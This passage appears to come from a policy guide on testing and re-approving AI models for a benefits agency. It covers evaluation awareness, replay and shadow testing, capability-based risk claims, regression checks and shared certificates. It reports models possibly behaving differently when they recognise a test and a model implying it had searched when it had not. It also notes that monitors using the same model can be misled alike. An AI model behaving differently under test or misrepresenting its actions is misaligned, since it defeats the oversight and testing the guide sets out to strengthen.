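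*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.92 for people. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognize a test, but Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 offers some evidence that they can. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognizing tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

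The problem was still open in 2026. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model's written reasoning may also become a less dependable sign of whether it suspects a test, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

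One response is to test on real work. In December 2025, OpenAI described tests made from past ChatGPT conversations. Staff removed identifying details, deleted the last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. The tests showed that GPT-5.1 was using a web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something, a behavior few testers would have thought to test for.

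Replaying old conversations works less well for agents. If the new model opens a record that the old model didn't, the log won't contain that record's contents. Testers then have to simulate them, and the simulation may again look like a test. Old traffic also reflects the old deployment, so agency A's conversations would contain no emails from claimants. Agency B would need legal authority to use people's letters for testing.

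B can instead run a new version alongside the current one on live cases, without letting it send anything. Caseworkers would see only the current version's drafts, and a separate team would grade a sample of drafts from both versions. This tests the new version on real files and incoming messages, but not how claimants respond to its emails.

For a first deployment, B can compare its test results with its first month of use. The 3,700 clean emails in its tests supported a rate of at most 0.1 percent, or 20 bad drafts in 20,000. If caseworkers reject 60 in 20,000, the tests missed something, whether because the assistant recognized that it was being tested or because the invented files were too tidy. B can narrow the assistant's use before it knows the cause.

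### When risk is low because the model is not capable enough

Anthropic argues in its August report that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed the argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

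The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers still disagreed with much of the company's reasoning, so their agreement on the conclusion deserves some weight.

An approval that relies on a model's limited capability can become invalid if the model improves or its permissions expand. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten independent steps and the model completes each one 70 percent of the time. The whole plan would succeed in about 3 percent of attempts. With a stronger model that completes each step 95 percent of the time, it would succeed in about 60 percent. If an administrator instead gave the old model broader permissions that cut the plan to two steps, it would succeed in 49 percent. A check for model updates would miss this change in permissions because the model's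 name and version would stay the same.

An enforced limit, such as the block on unrecorded addresses, is less fragile than a claim that the model is unable to do something. B should therefore mark each claim in its package that depends on such an inability, and treat it as expired when the model is replaced or given a new permission.

Developers' own assessments have changed quickly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic extended to future models within a stated scope. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic made a claim about automated research that applied to "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

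"Less capable" is also a difficult limit to apply, because a new model may be better at some things and worse at others. The difference is also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

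A "low" risk rating can be close to a boundary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review from the same month, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

All these assessments concern catastrophes. An agency can't use a "low" rating as evidence that its assistant will keep a claimant's diagnosis private.

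### When the provider changes the model

B may hear about a new model only after the vendor has installed it, as FedRAMP's notice periods allow. If the vendor offers a fixed version, B should use it and follow these steps when a new one arrives:

1. Keep a regression set of past cases with correct answers. Include earlier failures, forbidden requests, hostile text and persuasive letters from third parties.
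2. Run both versions on the set with the same prompt, tools and filters.
3. Compare the results case by case.
4. Accept the new version, accept it for fewer functions, or go back to the old one.

Suppose the old version handles 970 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one 958. The new version fixes 6 old failures but introduces 18 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time, so the drop is probably real. B should read the 18 cases. If 15 involve one redesigned form, B could accept the new version for everything else. If the new version discloses a confidential address in any of the 18, B should keep the old version regardless of the new one's other results.

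The test set becomes less useful as staff adjust the prompt to pass it. B should keep a few hundred cases hidden from the people who write the prompt and replace some every quarter with cases from recent work. It should also keep the oldest cases, because only they allow comparisons across several versions.

Even with the version fixed, the vendor may change its filters or route some requests to another model, as Anthropic did in its coding tests. Running 50 cases from the set each morning would reveal a large change within a day but would probably miss a small one.

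B can go back to an old version only while the vendor still runs it. B's contract should keep both versions available long enough for B to finish the comparison. B would also have to restore the old prompt and filters, and check any notes or records that the new version wrote. If the old version is gone, B can instead switch off the functions that failed and have caseworkers do that work.

### The case against constant re-testing

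Checking 3,700 emails at five minutes each takes about 308 hours. If B repeated this for monthly updates, it would need almost two full-time staff for this one test. Those people could otherwise look for problems that no existing test covers.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If B runs 20 independent checks on each update, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing when nothing is wrong, at least one will fail on 64 percent of the updates that have no problem. Staff who see a failure after most updates will learn to ignore failures. B can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before a minor check counts as failed, and by repeating a failed check on new cases before acting.

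The most serious drawback of re-testing is that it delays security fixes. Suppose the vendor fixes a flaw that lets attackers steal data, such as EchoLeak. If B spends two weeks re-testing before it accepts the fix, attackers have two weeks to study the announcement and use the flaw against B.

A security fix can impair a model, so installing every fix without testing isn't safe either. B can sort fixes by what they change. A patch to server software that leaves the model, prompt and filters alone needs a quick check that the service still works. If the fix is a new model or filter, B could install it the same day, run the regression set, and have the assistant produce drafts without sending them until the results are in. The full email test can follow.

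Some changes, such as a gradual shift in the mix of cases, happen without an update that would trigger a test. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considers periodic risk assessment more promising than a single assessment at a model's release. B could combine short checks after each update with a full test once or twice a year, and run the full test early if monitoring shows that a threshold has been crossed.

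### One package, many agencies

If forty agencies rely on the same package, a flaw that its assessors missed is present at all forty. Suppose instead that each agency did its own assessment and had a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one agency found it would be 87 percent. A single assessor would have to be far more thorough to match that. But the other agencies would benefit only if the one that found the flaw told them, and forty rushed assessments that follow the same checklist are hardly independent.

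Sharing also makes repairs faster, since a vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Agencies can keep that advantage and still look for different flaws if they reuse the assessment of the vendor's servers and use the time saved to test their own connections. They should then report what they find to everyone who relies on the package.

Extra safeguards can also share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot's backup components may depend on the same software or power supply. If B used a second copy of the vendor's model to monitor the assistant, a hostile sentence that misled the assistant might also mislead the copy, and a single outage would stop both.

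When someone finds a shared flaw, each agency has to learn that its approval is affected. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed, machine-readable certificate for each deployment. It would state the approved scope, the conditions, the expiry date and whether the authority has revoked it. It would also include a fingerprint of the evidence, so that nobody could alter the evidence unnoticed. An incident, a drop in performance or a change in the law could lead to the certificate's suspension.

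At B, the email tool could check the certificate before sending each message. If the authority suspended permission to send email, the tool would stop within minutes, but the system could still write summaries. Today, someone would have to identify and contact each agency that had relied on the package.

A signature proves who issued a certificate, but not that the evidence behind it fits the deployment. Software can check the model version and the number of emails, but it can't check whether a caseworker really read a draft. Saparning's scoring rule also needs correcting. It approves a system only if its scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability all reach a minimum, but the paper defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm. Taken literally, the rule would reject a system because its risk was too low, so the risk score would have to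 be reversed to make higher scores mean lower risk.

Central revocation also creates a new way for many agencies to fail at once. A mistaken or forged suspension could stop benefit letters at forty agencies on the same morning. The authority could reduce that risk by requiring two officials to sign a suspension and by suspending single functions instead of whole systems. Each agency would also have to decide what its software does when it can't reach the certificate service. B might let summaries continue for a day but stop email at once, because a caseworker can correct a bad summary but can't recall a sent email.
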